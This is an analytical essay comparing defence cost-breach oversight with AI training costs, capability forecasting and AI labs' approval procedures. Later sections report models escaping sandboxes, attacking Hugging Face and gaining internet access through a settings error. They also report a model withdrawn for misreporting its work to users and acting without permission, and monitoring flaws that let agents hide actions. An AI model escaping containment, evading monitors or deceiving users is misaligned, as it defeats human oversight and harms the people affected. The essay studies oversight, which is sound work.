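The estimate therefore kept rising while the department reviewed it, though the size of the increase is less clear. A move from 37 to 81 per cent over the baseline is an increase of about a third, but ExchangeMonitor's *DOD to restructure Sentinel program* (2024) puts the July figure about 13 per cent above January's. The two comparisons probably use different prices, or one of them uses unit cost. The law did lead to a new estimate from the Pentagon's independent cost office, which was higher than the one that had triggered the review.

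Most of the cost growth was in the silos, launch centres and the work of converting them. LaPlante withdrew the Milestone B approval and told the Air Force to restructure the programme. Janes' *LGM-35A Sentinel missile programme EMD certification revoked amid Nunn-McCurdy budget breach* reported that the restructuring would take 18 to 24 months and that the cost would probably come down.

In February 2026 the restructuring was still going on. The Air Force estimated the cost at $141 billion or more, and GAO described the actual cost as uncertain. The Air Force had not finalised the launch facility's design more than five years after approving full development. In September the general in charge, Dale White, said of the new estimate, "I don't think we're anywhere near a number right now". But he was comfortable with what he had seen and expected a new Milestone B decision on time, according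 to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026). The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) had promised that decision by the end of the year.

Withdrawing the milestone sent Sentinel back to an earlier gate, but work continued, much as construction of HS2 has continued during its reset. The Air Force assembled a full-size inert missile on a test pad in California. In November it opened a building for preparing test flights, according to Defense Daily's *Components' Test Site for LGM-35A Sentinel Finishes Construction at Vandenberg*. In early December Interfax reported Northrop Grumman's announcement that the Air Force had approved flight tests for 2027.

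### How often programmes breach, and when

Only a critical breach can lead to a programme's termination. The Congressional Research Service reports 24 breaches in the ten years from 2012, of which 12 were critical. The other 12 required the department to report to Congress but not to justify continuing the programme.

The department's decision to certify a programme after a critical breach is weak evidence that the law fails, because a project can be worth finishing even if it should never have been started. The timing of the breaches is better evidence. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* found that nearly 40 per cent came after the decision to start production, when there was less left to restructure. Between 2012 and 2021, the share was more than half.

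Breaches were frequent in 2001 and 2009, the first years of new presidencies. The department told GAO that several programmes breached in 2001 because new managers decided to fund them at the level of higher independent estimates. Annual reports were missing in both years, which may also have shifted some breach dates. But if independent estimators already had higher figures, the breaches showed when someone chose to adopt those figures, and Congress could have asked for them sooner.

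Breaches fell from about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. Better estimates may be one reason. Another may be that costly work has moved to a faster route that the Pentagon uses for prototypes and quick purchases, which the law doesn't cover. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts planned spending on 23 of the most expensive programmes on that route at $49 billion or more. GAO also found that 18 of the 40 programmes that joined the route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology.

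### Did the late disclosure change anything?

The cost-breach law did not change the decision to build the Sentinel missile. Sunk costs and exit charges are the main reason for continuing HS2, but they can't have been the main reason for continuing Sentinel. The 2020 development contract was less than a tenth of the new estimate, so most of the money was still unspent in July 2024. LaPlante continued the program because he considered land-based missiles essential and found no cheaper way to meet the requirements. The department also argued that its existing nuclear systems had little or no service life to spare.

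That last argument looks weaker now. Because Sentinel is late, the Air Force may have to keep the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. GAO warns that this carries real risks, including to the supply of spare parts for test flights. Extending the old missile's life was supposedly too risky to choose instead of Sentinel, but the country may now have to do it anyway and pay for Sentinel as well. A full cost estimate in 2020 would have let Congress compare the two options while there was more time to prepare for either.

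The disclosure changed how the Air Force will build the system. LaPlante had treated the requirements as fixed in his certification, but they turned out to be negotiable. During the restructuring, White held what he called a hard conversation with the senior officers who set them, starting with the size of the launch control complexes, according to Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'*.

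The Air Force also decided to build new silos instead of converting the old ones. In a notice of 9 October 2026, it said the conversion plan "could not be carried forward" because of the cost and schedule risks, as The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos* reported. The Air Force traced the change in the notice to the restructuring order of July 2024. Engineers might have reached the same conclusion without any law, but an organisation in the middle of a contract rarely reopens its basic design unless forced to.

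None of the accounts of the breach shows that anyone in the Air Force knew in 2020 that converting the silos would fail, so a duty to disclose known costs might have revealed nothing. A Norwegian-style review would have had a better chance of exposing the problem. It would normally have required a finished preliminary design before the vote, and outsiders would have asked how anyone knew that Minuteman-era silos could take a larger missile. A RAND study of Air Force programmes, which the Congressional Research Service cites, found that those with extreme cost growth had typically passed Milestone B too early.

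POGO, which campaigns against government waste, complains in its fact sheet *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* that the law is reactive and lets the secretary of defence reinstate a programme whatever its overruns. Both points are true of Sentinel, though the second would matter less if the initial approval process were better. The Air Force may repeat the earlier mistake. It wants its new Milestone B approval by the end of 2026, but it doesn't expect to finish the environmental review of the new silo sites, some of them on land it has yet to acquire, until spring 2028.

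## What can be known before an AI training run: cost and capabilities

Before a training run, the computation that produces a model, an AI developer can estimate the price of the run fairly closely but doesn't know exactly what the model will be able to do. The run is also a small part of the model's total cost. Canada's defence officials had nearly the opposite problem in 2006, when they knew that a modified Chinook would still be a transport helicopter but had no firm price for the changes.

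### The $5.6 million training run

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an unusually clear account of one training run in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It measured the work in GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for one hour) and assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
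| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text, in this case 14.8 trillion tokens. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems.

DeepSeek could have estimated most of this before it began. Researchers commonly approximate the number of operations in a training run as 6ND, as Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

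Dividing the total computation by what one chip does in an hour gives the GPU-hours. Chips never reach their top speed in practice. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pre-training on this type of chip runs at 15 to 35 per cent of top speed. On that assumption, DeepSeek's pre-training should have taken between 1.7 and 4.0 million GPU-hours, and it took 2.66 million. A developer knows its own efficiency from trial runs, so it could give a narrower range than an outsider.

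The price per hour is harder to estimate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a similar formula to DeepSeek-V3 and gets about 2.5 million hours, a tenth below the reported total. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes much cheaper chips. Denain and Wu use prices from $1.50 to $3.00 per hour, at which the same run would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

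The price also depends on how far ahead the developer buys. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of the first half. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), $5 billion of computing capacity came from short-term deals that cost significantly more than multi-year ones. (Many of the multi-year contracts are non-cancellable, though.)

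Through luck or care, DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model and repeat work. At $2 per chip per hour, its 2,048 chips cost about $98,000 a day, so losing a week would have added nearly $700,000, or 12 per cent, to the cost of the run. Nobody can promise beforehand that a run will go smoothly, but a developer with records of earlier runs could use the time lost in them to calculate P50 and P85 budgets, like those Norway calculates for roads.

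### Research and failed ideas

DeepSeek pointed out that its $5.576 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure is accurate for what it covers, but it is misleading if taken for the whole cost, as was the $2.022 billion in the first Chinook submission.

During post-training, DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to V3 from one of its R1 models. The total presumably also leaves out the cost of making that R1 model, since it covers only V3's official training.

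*DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on a new model design, is a small example of fuller disclosure. Its published language-modelling experiments took about 3,700 GPU-hours. The researchers also reported spending about 7,000 GPU-hours on variants and tests left out of the main paper, so the published results account for roughly a third of the computing.

The best evidence on this share for companies comes from Denain and Wu, who work with the research institute Epoch AI. They compared what each company spent on final training runs, which produced its released models, with its total spending on computing for research and development.

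| Company and period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | R&D computing for each $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

If DeepSeek fell in the same range as the three companies, its $5.576 million of final training would imply $25 million to $58 million of R&D computing. This is only a guide to the size of the omission, because DeepSeek wasn't one of the companies used to set the range.

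The shares are rough estimates. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research spending when they went public, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of most final runs. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost they estimated at $5 million to $51 million. Without that model, the share drops to about 12 per cent.

The OpenAI estimate depends on second-hand figures. Epoch AI took the company's spending from press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. For GPT-4.5, one of the largest models in the estimate, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Multiplying the low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the high values gives $1.2 billion. OpenAI has also grown much larger since then, so the old share may no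 longer apply. It committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

Even with these errors, final runs are clearly a minority of the spending. By the time a developer asks to start one, it has already paid for many of the experiments behind it, so a gate at that point comes late financially, much like the one at which Canada approved the modified Chinook. An approving body that wants a say over the research budget has to see it earlier, when the developer plans the programme. A gate just before the final run is still early for assessing risk, because the model doesn't exist yet.

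### Staff, customers and later versions

Share prospectuses also show the costs other than research computing. Epoch AI extracted the following from those of MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Share of total spending in 2025 | MiniMax (January to September) | Z.ai (January to June) |
|---|---|---|
| R&D computing | 45% | 59% |
| Computing to serve users | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 15% | 23% |
| Other | 27% | 15% |

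Based on the two tables, final runs made up about 10 per cent of MiniMax's total spending and 7 per cent of Z.ai's. These figures are rough because the periods differ. Epoch AI's two analyses also give almost the same sum for MiniMax's research computing, even though one covers nine months and the other twelve, so one of them probably has the wrong dates.

The cost of serving users depends on how many there are. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion (27 per cent) on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that free users accounted for at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

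A year earlier, serving customers had taken 44 per cent. Over that year, the cost of serving customers more than doubled, the cost of research rose from about $1.2 billion to $5.9 billion, and revenue grew fourteenfold. A developer that planned for 2026 using the 2025 proportions would have been badly wrong. Anthropic runs its computers as a shared pool and did not disclose how it decides the split, so the cost of any one model can't be worked out from the totals.

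Selling Claude cost more than running it for customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that sales, marketing and partnership costs rose to $3.2 billion for the half-year from $120 million, mostly because of fees to partners such as the cloud companies that resell the model.

Outsiders had estimated the totals fairly accurately. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 computing costs at $6.8 billion, and the prospectus gave $7.33 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). But an approving body shouldn't have to estimate a figure that the applicant has in its accounts.

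Testing adds to the cost throughout. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly released model, criticizes single dollar figures like DeepSeek's and instead reports how long the work took. The team had to run several post-training experiments to find good settings because there is less theory to guide that stage. One round of trial runs should have taken about 18 hours but stretched over several days because the computers were unstable. The team also evaluated the model repeatedly between stages. Pre-training hours do not include any of this work.

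Some of the remaining costs are easier to state. A developer knows what it has agreed to pay for data and what its staff earn. If it owns its chips, it knows what they cost, though it has to decide how much of that to charge to each model. But the cost of monitoring for misuse after release, like the cost of serving, rises with the number of users.

Later versions of a model can be surprisingly cheap to train. DeepSeek built R1-Zero, a model that reasons at length before answering, by further training V3's base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of the pre-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $200,000. An approving body that looked only at cost would hardly notice such an update, even though the resulting model was very different. The developer should disclose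 the update, whatever its cost, if it is a planned modification.

### How developers predict loss

Developers can forecast one measure of a model's quality well, which is its loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token across a large amount of text. It is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A loss of 1.7 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 18 per cent.

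As developers use more computing, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law:

L(C) = E + a / C^b

Here C is the amount of computing, E is a floor that the loss would not fall below with any amount of computing, and a and b set how far above the floor the loss starts and how quickly it falls toward it. A developer trains several small models, fits E, a and b to their losses, and uses those values to predict the loss of a large model.

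Suppose three small runs use 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computing and reach losses of 3.1, 2.3 and 1.9. The first hundredfold increase cut the loss by 0.8 and the second by 0.4. If each further hundredfold increase brings half the gain of the last, a run of 1,000,000 units should cut the loss by another 0.2, to 1.7. The formula fits these figures with E = 1.5, a = 1.6 and b = 0.15. Together, the three small runs use about 1 per cent as much computing as the large one.

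In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from much smaller training runs. It also forecast success on some programming problems, but said that other abilities remained hard to predict.

Even for loss, the formula holds only if the large run uses the same design and the same sort of data as the small ones. Zheng and colleagues point out that the two best-known studies, from 2020 and 2022, fitted their curves to existing results without testing them on larger runs. The studies also gave conflicting advice, with the 2020 study recommending increasing model size faster than the amount of data and the 2022 study recommending increasing both equally.

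### Why loss does not settle what a model can do

An approving body wants to know whether the model can write reliable software or find security flaws that an attacker could use, and a loss of 1.7 is little help in judging that.

Loss is an average over all tokens. A model can get much better at chemistry while its loss barely changes, because few of the tokens are about chemistry. Many useful tasks also require a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 50-step task about 0.5 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent accuracy per step, it completes the task 8 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 61 per cent of the time. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump on the whole task.

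The size of a training run isn't a reliable guide to capability either. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI used less computing to train it, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains.

Researchers have tried to predict task scores directly, with mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that scores closely followed a simple linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could change the trend completely.

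*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A neural network trained to predict models' accuracy on 66 tasks had an average error of 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped curve. The network also worked on kinds of model that were not in its training data.

These results are compatible because the neural network relies on a model's scores from earlier points in training. It can extend a forecast once training is under way but is less useful before training starts. The average error can also be small even when the error on the task that matters is large. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards if a model scores above 50 per cent on a test of hacking skill, and the forecast is 47. Because such forecasts are typically off by 3 or 4 points, the approving body can't tell from this one whether the model will need the safeguards.

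A model's scores also depend on the material users give it. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) improves on forecasts based on computing alone by including how much text the model receives with each question. The experiments covered versions of two Llama-2 models, which were small and old by then, so it's unclear how well the method works for frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. But a forecast for a model answering short questions may well be too low when the same model is given a large set of documents.

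### Forecasting the gains from reinforcement learning

Forecasts now need to cover reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a grader or program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. R1-Zero got its extra training this way.

Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with this kind of training. They used an S-shaped curve:

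R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting value, and A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited computing. R is halfway from R₀ to A when the amount of computing, C, reaches C_mid, and B determines how steeply R rises.

For example, if a model started at 20 per cent and had a ceiling of 60 per cent, a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1, it would solve 40 per cent of the problems after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50 per cent after 30,000 and 56 per cent after 90,000.

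In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training on mathematics problems and used it to predict the results of the next 50,000. The actual results followed the prediction closely. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02 either way.

That margin applies only if the developer doesn't change the training method. In one of their experiments, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, an increase of more than four times the margin. Methods that did best in short runs sometimes fell behind in long ones. A developer that expects to improve its method partway through, as most do, should disclose that and treat its first forecast as provisional.

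The forecast also covered only performance on test problems from the same collection as the training problems, and the researchers left open how well the gains would carry over to other work. Some runs with small batches (few problems per training step) kept improving on the test problems after their scores on outside benchmarks had stalled. An applicant could therefore show the approving body an accurate forecast of a score that had become a poor measure of performance on other work.

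*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports caution in forecasting capabilities. Forecasts of mathematics and average scores were reliable up to about twice the computing already used, but forecasts for coding and planning varied more. A simpler formula, in which each doubling of computing adds the same gain, fitted the paper's data about as well as the S-shaped curve.

Two formulas that predict similar scores early in a run can predict very different ones later. In the example above, the score rose by 10 points when computing tripled from 10,000 to 30,000 hours. The simpler formula would add 10 points for each further tripling and reach 70 per cent at 270,000 hours, while the S-shaped curve gives 59 per cent. A developer with only the early results can't be sure which forecast is right.

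Forecasts can extend to larger training runs when they predict something less specific. Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained game-playing agents and tried to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times more computing. They couldn't predict the agents' raw game scores, which didn't rise smoothly, but they could predict Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They calculated the ratings by counting which of two agents did better on the same set of games. In one game, ten times more computing added about 241 points, which on the usual Elo scale means doing better than the weaker agent about 80 per cent of the time.

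But a rating of this kind only compares agents with each other. An approving body can learn from it that the next agent will be better than the last, but not whether that agent can do a particular dangerous thing. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that scaling laws exist for every kind of reinforcement learning, since in one of their games the best model size didn't grow steadily with the amount of computing.

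### What to state as a number, a range or a test

A developer could truthfully give an approving body the following before a large run.

| Form | What the developer can disclose |
|---|---|
| Number | Money already spent on research and experiments; signed contracts and the cost of leaving them; planned model size, data and chips; training stages and updates it already intends |
| Range | GPU-hours, including lost time; price per hour; research still to do; staff, testing and monitoring; the cost of serving users at different levels of demand; final loss; average scores on familiar tests |
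| Test at a named point | Particular dangerous abilities; performance on unfamiliar work; what the model can do with tools or after reinforcement learning |

The first row lists what the developer knows or has decided, so an approving body can fairly blame the developer for leaving any of it out. The ranges should come with the method used to produce them and the errors of earlier forecasts. The range for serving costs may be very wide, but it can still show what happens if demand is half or double the plan.

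A precise forecast of the abilities in the last row would be misleading, so the developer should commit to measuring them instead. It can schedule tests before most of the money is spent. DeepSeek's pre-training used 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, so a test after 5 trillion tokens would have come after about $1.8 million of spending, a third of the run's cost.

A good result at that point would not be enough to approve the finished model, because post-training can bring out abilities that a half-trained model doesn't show. The developer would need to test again during reinforcement learning. If forecasts are reliable up to about twice the computing already used, testing at each doubling makes sense. For a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, that could mean tests at 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and another at the end. The interval should be shorter for abilities that are harder to forecast,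 such as coding.

The developer can use the results in a safety case, a structured argument that the next step is safe enough. But before the run starts, it should specify the tests and the scores that would make it pause or add safeguards. If it sets those scores after seeing the results, when most of the money has been spent and a release date is approaching, it will be tempted to set them so that the model passes.

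## How AI companies approve their own training runs and releases

The people who propose training or releasing an AI model usually work for the same company as the people who approve it. The company also writes its own rules for the decision, apart from some legal duties to report. OpenAI published a procedure for approving training runs in September 2026, after its models had broken out of their test environments that summer. By the end of September it had also paused training twice and dropped a trained model, so readers can compare the procedure with a short record of decisions.

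### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a similar definition and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to decisions about whether to develop a system, which includes training it, and whether to deploy it.

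To meet this definition, the developer has to make a claim, say where it applies, break it into smaller claims and give evidence for each, so good test results alone aren't enough.

Suppose a developer wants to continue a reinforcement-learning run and claims that the model won't reach any computer outside its sandbox, the isolated environment where it works during training. The developer's tests suggest that the sandbox holds in 99 of 100 serious escape attempts, and that monitors stop nine out of ten escapes in time. The developer concludes that one attempt in 1,000 would get past both.

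A reviewer who reads the written argument can see that its weak step is the multiplication, which is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently. If one network fault lets the model out and also hides its traffic from the monitors, the true figure could be close to one in 100. A reviewer who saw only the two test scores would not know that the developer was relying on independence. If someone later finds a new network fault, they can also use the written argument to look up which claim depended on that part of the network.

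The stated setting matters because a model can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. An argument that a model is safe to run in a sandbox doesn't justify giving it to staff, who may connect it to their messages and source code.

### OpenAI's procedure for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required before the company continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the approval steps:

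1. The training team writes the safety document, which covers how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the document. They include the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.
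4. Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can read the document. Auditors get enough access to check that what it says is valid.
5. If a new finding, such as a security hole, could undermine the argument, the company carries out a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The senior leader in charge of a training run is accountable for its safety document and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews.

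Giving each reviewer a veto makes a bad run less likely to get through. If each of three reviewers has an even chance of spotting a serious flaw, and they judge independently, at least one will spot it about 88 per cent of the time. But vetoes also block more sound runs. If each reviewer would wrongly stop a sound run 10 per cent of the time, together they would stop about 27 per cent.

But reviewers who read the same document don't judge independently. If the training team omitted the flaw, all three may miss it, just as every member of Canada's Treasury Board read that the Chinook was off-the-shelf. The dissenting report is probably the most valuable step, because it can give the reviewers information the training team didn't. How well it works depends on whether its author can examine the training records or only the team's write-up.

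The safety document covers only safety and leaves out what the company has already spent, its planned release date, and the computing it must pay for even if the run stops. Reviewers would want this information because it shows how much pressure the team was under when it wrote its safety argument. The approval gate also comes too late to control much of the spending, since the company has already paid for the research and pre-training.

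### Which parts were in force

OpenAI's statements about its safety cases aren't quite consistent. In mid-September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company now wrote explicit safety cases before frontier reinforcement-learning runs that it expected to add substantially to a model's abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Two weeks later OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Most likely, the company was already writing documents of some kind but didn't think they were good enough to call safety cases.

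| Part of the procedure | Status in late 2026, by OpenAI's own account |
|---|---|
| Safety document before a major reinforcement-learning run | In use, but short of the standard for a safety case |
| Dissenting report, individual vetoes, auditor access, plan for pausing | Recommended in September, when OpenAI was putting them into practice |
| Safety review before staff use a model and before its release | Required |
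| Review by the Safety Advisory Group, oversight by the board's safety committee | Possible, but not promised for every decision |

The last two rows come from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). It divides a model's life into three stages: research, when the model stays in sandboxes; internal deployment, when staff use it for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach.

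The Indian Express pointed out that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an earlier document, covers the company's released models but only some of the risks from models in internal use. The November account therefore fills an important gap. Once staff start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's code and internal messages. A model that misuses this access can do damage before anyone outside the company has heard of the model.

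Internal use can also reveal faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July, staff making limited use of a model trained to work on long tasks saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not caught. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. A safety review before internal use would presumably have relied on the same pre-deployment tests, so the company also needs to be able to withdraw a model after approving it.

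### Two pauses in training

Also in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, its next model, might have reached the "Critical" level of skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy since 2023, requires safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, and also during development for those at the "Critical" level.

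OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its research systems. It held back its largest planned run for longer so that it could first do smaller runs, see how the model behaved and check that the safeguards worked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

OpenAI reported that the work caused significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A developer that had included monitoring and possible pauses in its plan for the run could have shown its managers some of these costs and delays beforehand.

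The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a settings error in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI had spent part of the summer strengthening these barriers, so the escape weakened any argument that relied on them. The company responded by stopping other runs too, eight days before it published the guideline that recommends doing so. It has since built a control that can cut off research models' output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

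Incidents prompted both pauses. The pauses show that OpenAI can stop work in progress, even at some cost, but they are weaker evidence that its reviewers would refuse a run before anything had gone wrong. The hold on the largest run is the closest example of such a refusal, because OpenAI wanted more evidence before the run began.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had put on sale earlier that month. thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor, because it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that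 might be unsafe.

OpenAI had already paid for the training, so the decision shows that a late gate can still refuse.

This refusal was easier than most, though. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model (the product of pre-training) for further reinforcement learning, so it lost only part of what it had spent. It also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and, unlike Britain if it cancelled HS2, had no contractor to compensate.

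The faults would also have annoyed customers, who don't want an assistant that lies about its work. Altman told a television interviewer that the decision was in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. There were therefore both safety and commercial reasons for the decision. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that put other people at risk, when a rival was about to release something similar.

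### Who approves and what they know

OpenAI's leadership formally holds the power to approve a release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, which the leadership can accept or reject, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. That committee has had the power to delay releases since 2024, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

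The training guidelines are stronger because a single senior reviewer can refuse a run. thezvi would also like the board and technical staff to have vetoes, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. Vetoes for board members outside management would probably make the most difference, since the research lead who reviews a run may also want its results.

In Canada, the department that wanted the helicopters did not tell ministers about the modifications, but at OpenAI some of the people in charge knew about the risk. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation republished by DT Next, reports that two employees emailed executives months before the Hugging Face attack to warn that new models were not being properly monitored during testing. According to the investigation, the executives replied that the tests had to move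 as fast as possible to keep to the release date, and added no further protections. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took safety reports seriously and recognised that it needed to move faster on security.

If that account is right, better disclosure to the executives would not have been enough, because they already had the warning and a reason to discount it. Under the new guidelines, the same two employees might have written the dissenting report, and the training team would have had to answer it. The chief scientist or the head of safety could then have stopped the test but would not have been required to.

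People also may not follow the procedure. Canada's National Defence, for example, skipped some of the review meetings set out in its own guide. Only someone with access to OpenAI's records could find a similar lapse there, such as a dissenting report written after the training run had started.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI had already tried a small version of this from 21 July to 11 August, when two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring models.

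External evaluators found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, one of which could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. That is a serious flaw for a safety case, which may rely on the monitors to catch whatever gets past the sandbox. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

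OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose what it had removed.

In October Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. It told its employees to share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model design, which it thought too likely to leak. The exception could matter because researchers at OpenAI had warned that new designs might make models harder to understand or control, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

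OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
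| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

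Apollo's terms improve on the summer pilot. If OpenAI redacts something, Apollo can explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee, it must confirm the information independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can say so. Readers should at least be able to tell where information is missing from its reports.

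The assessors still have much less access than an employee. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

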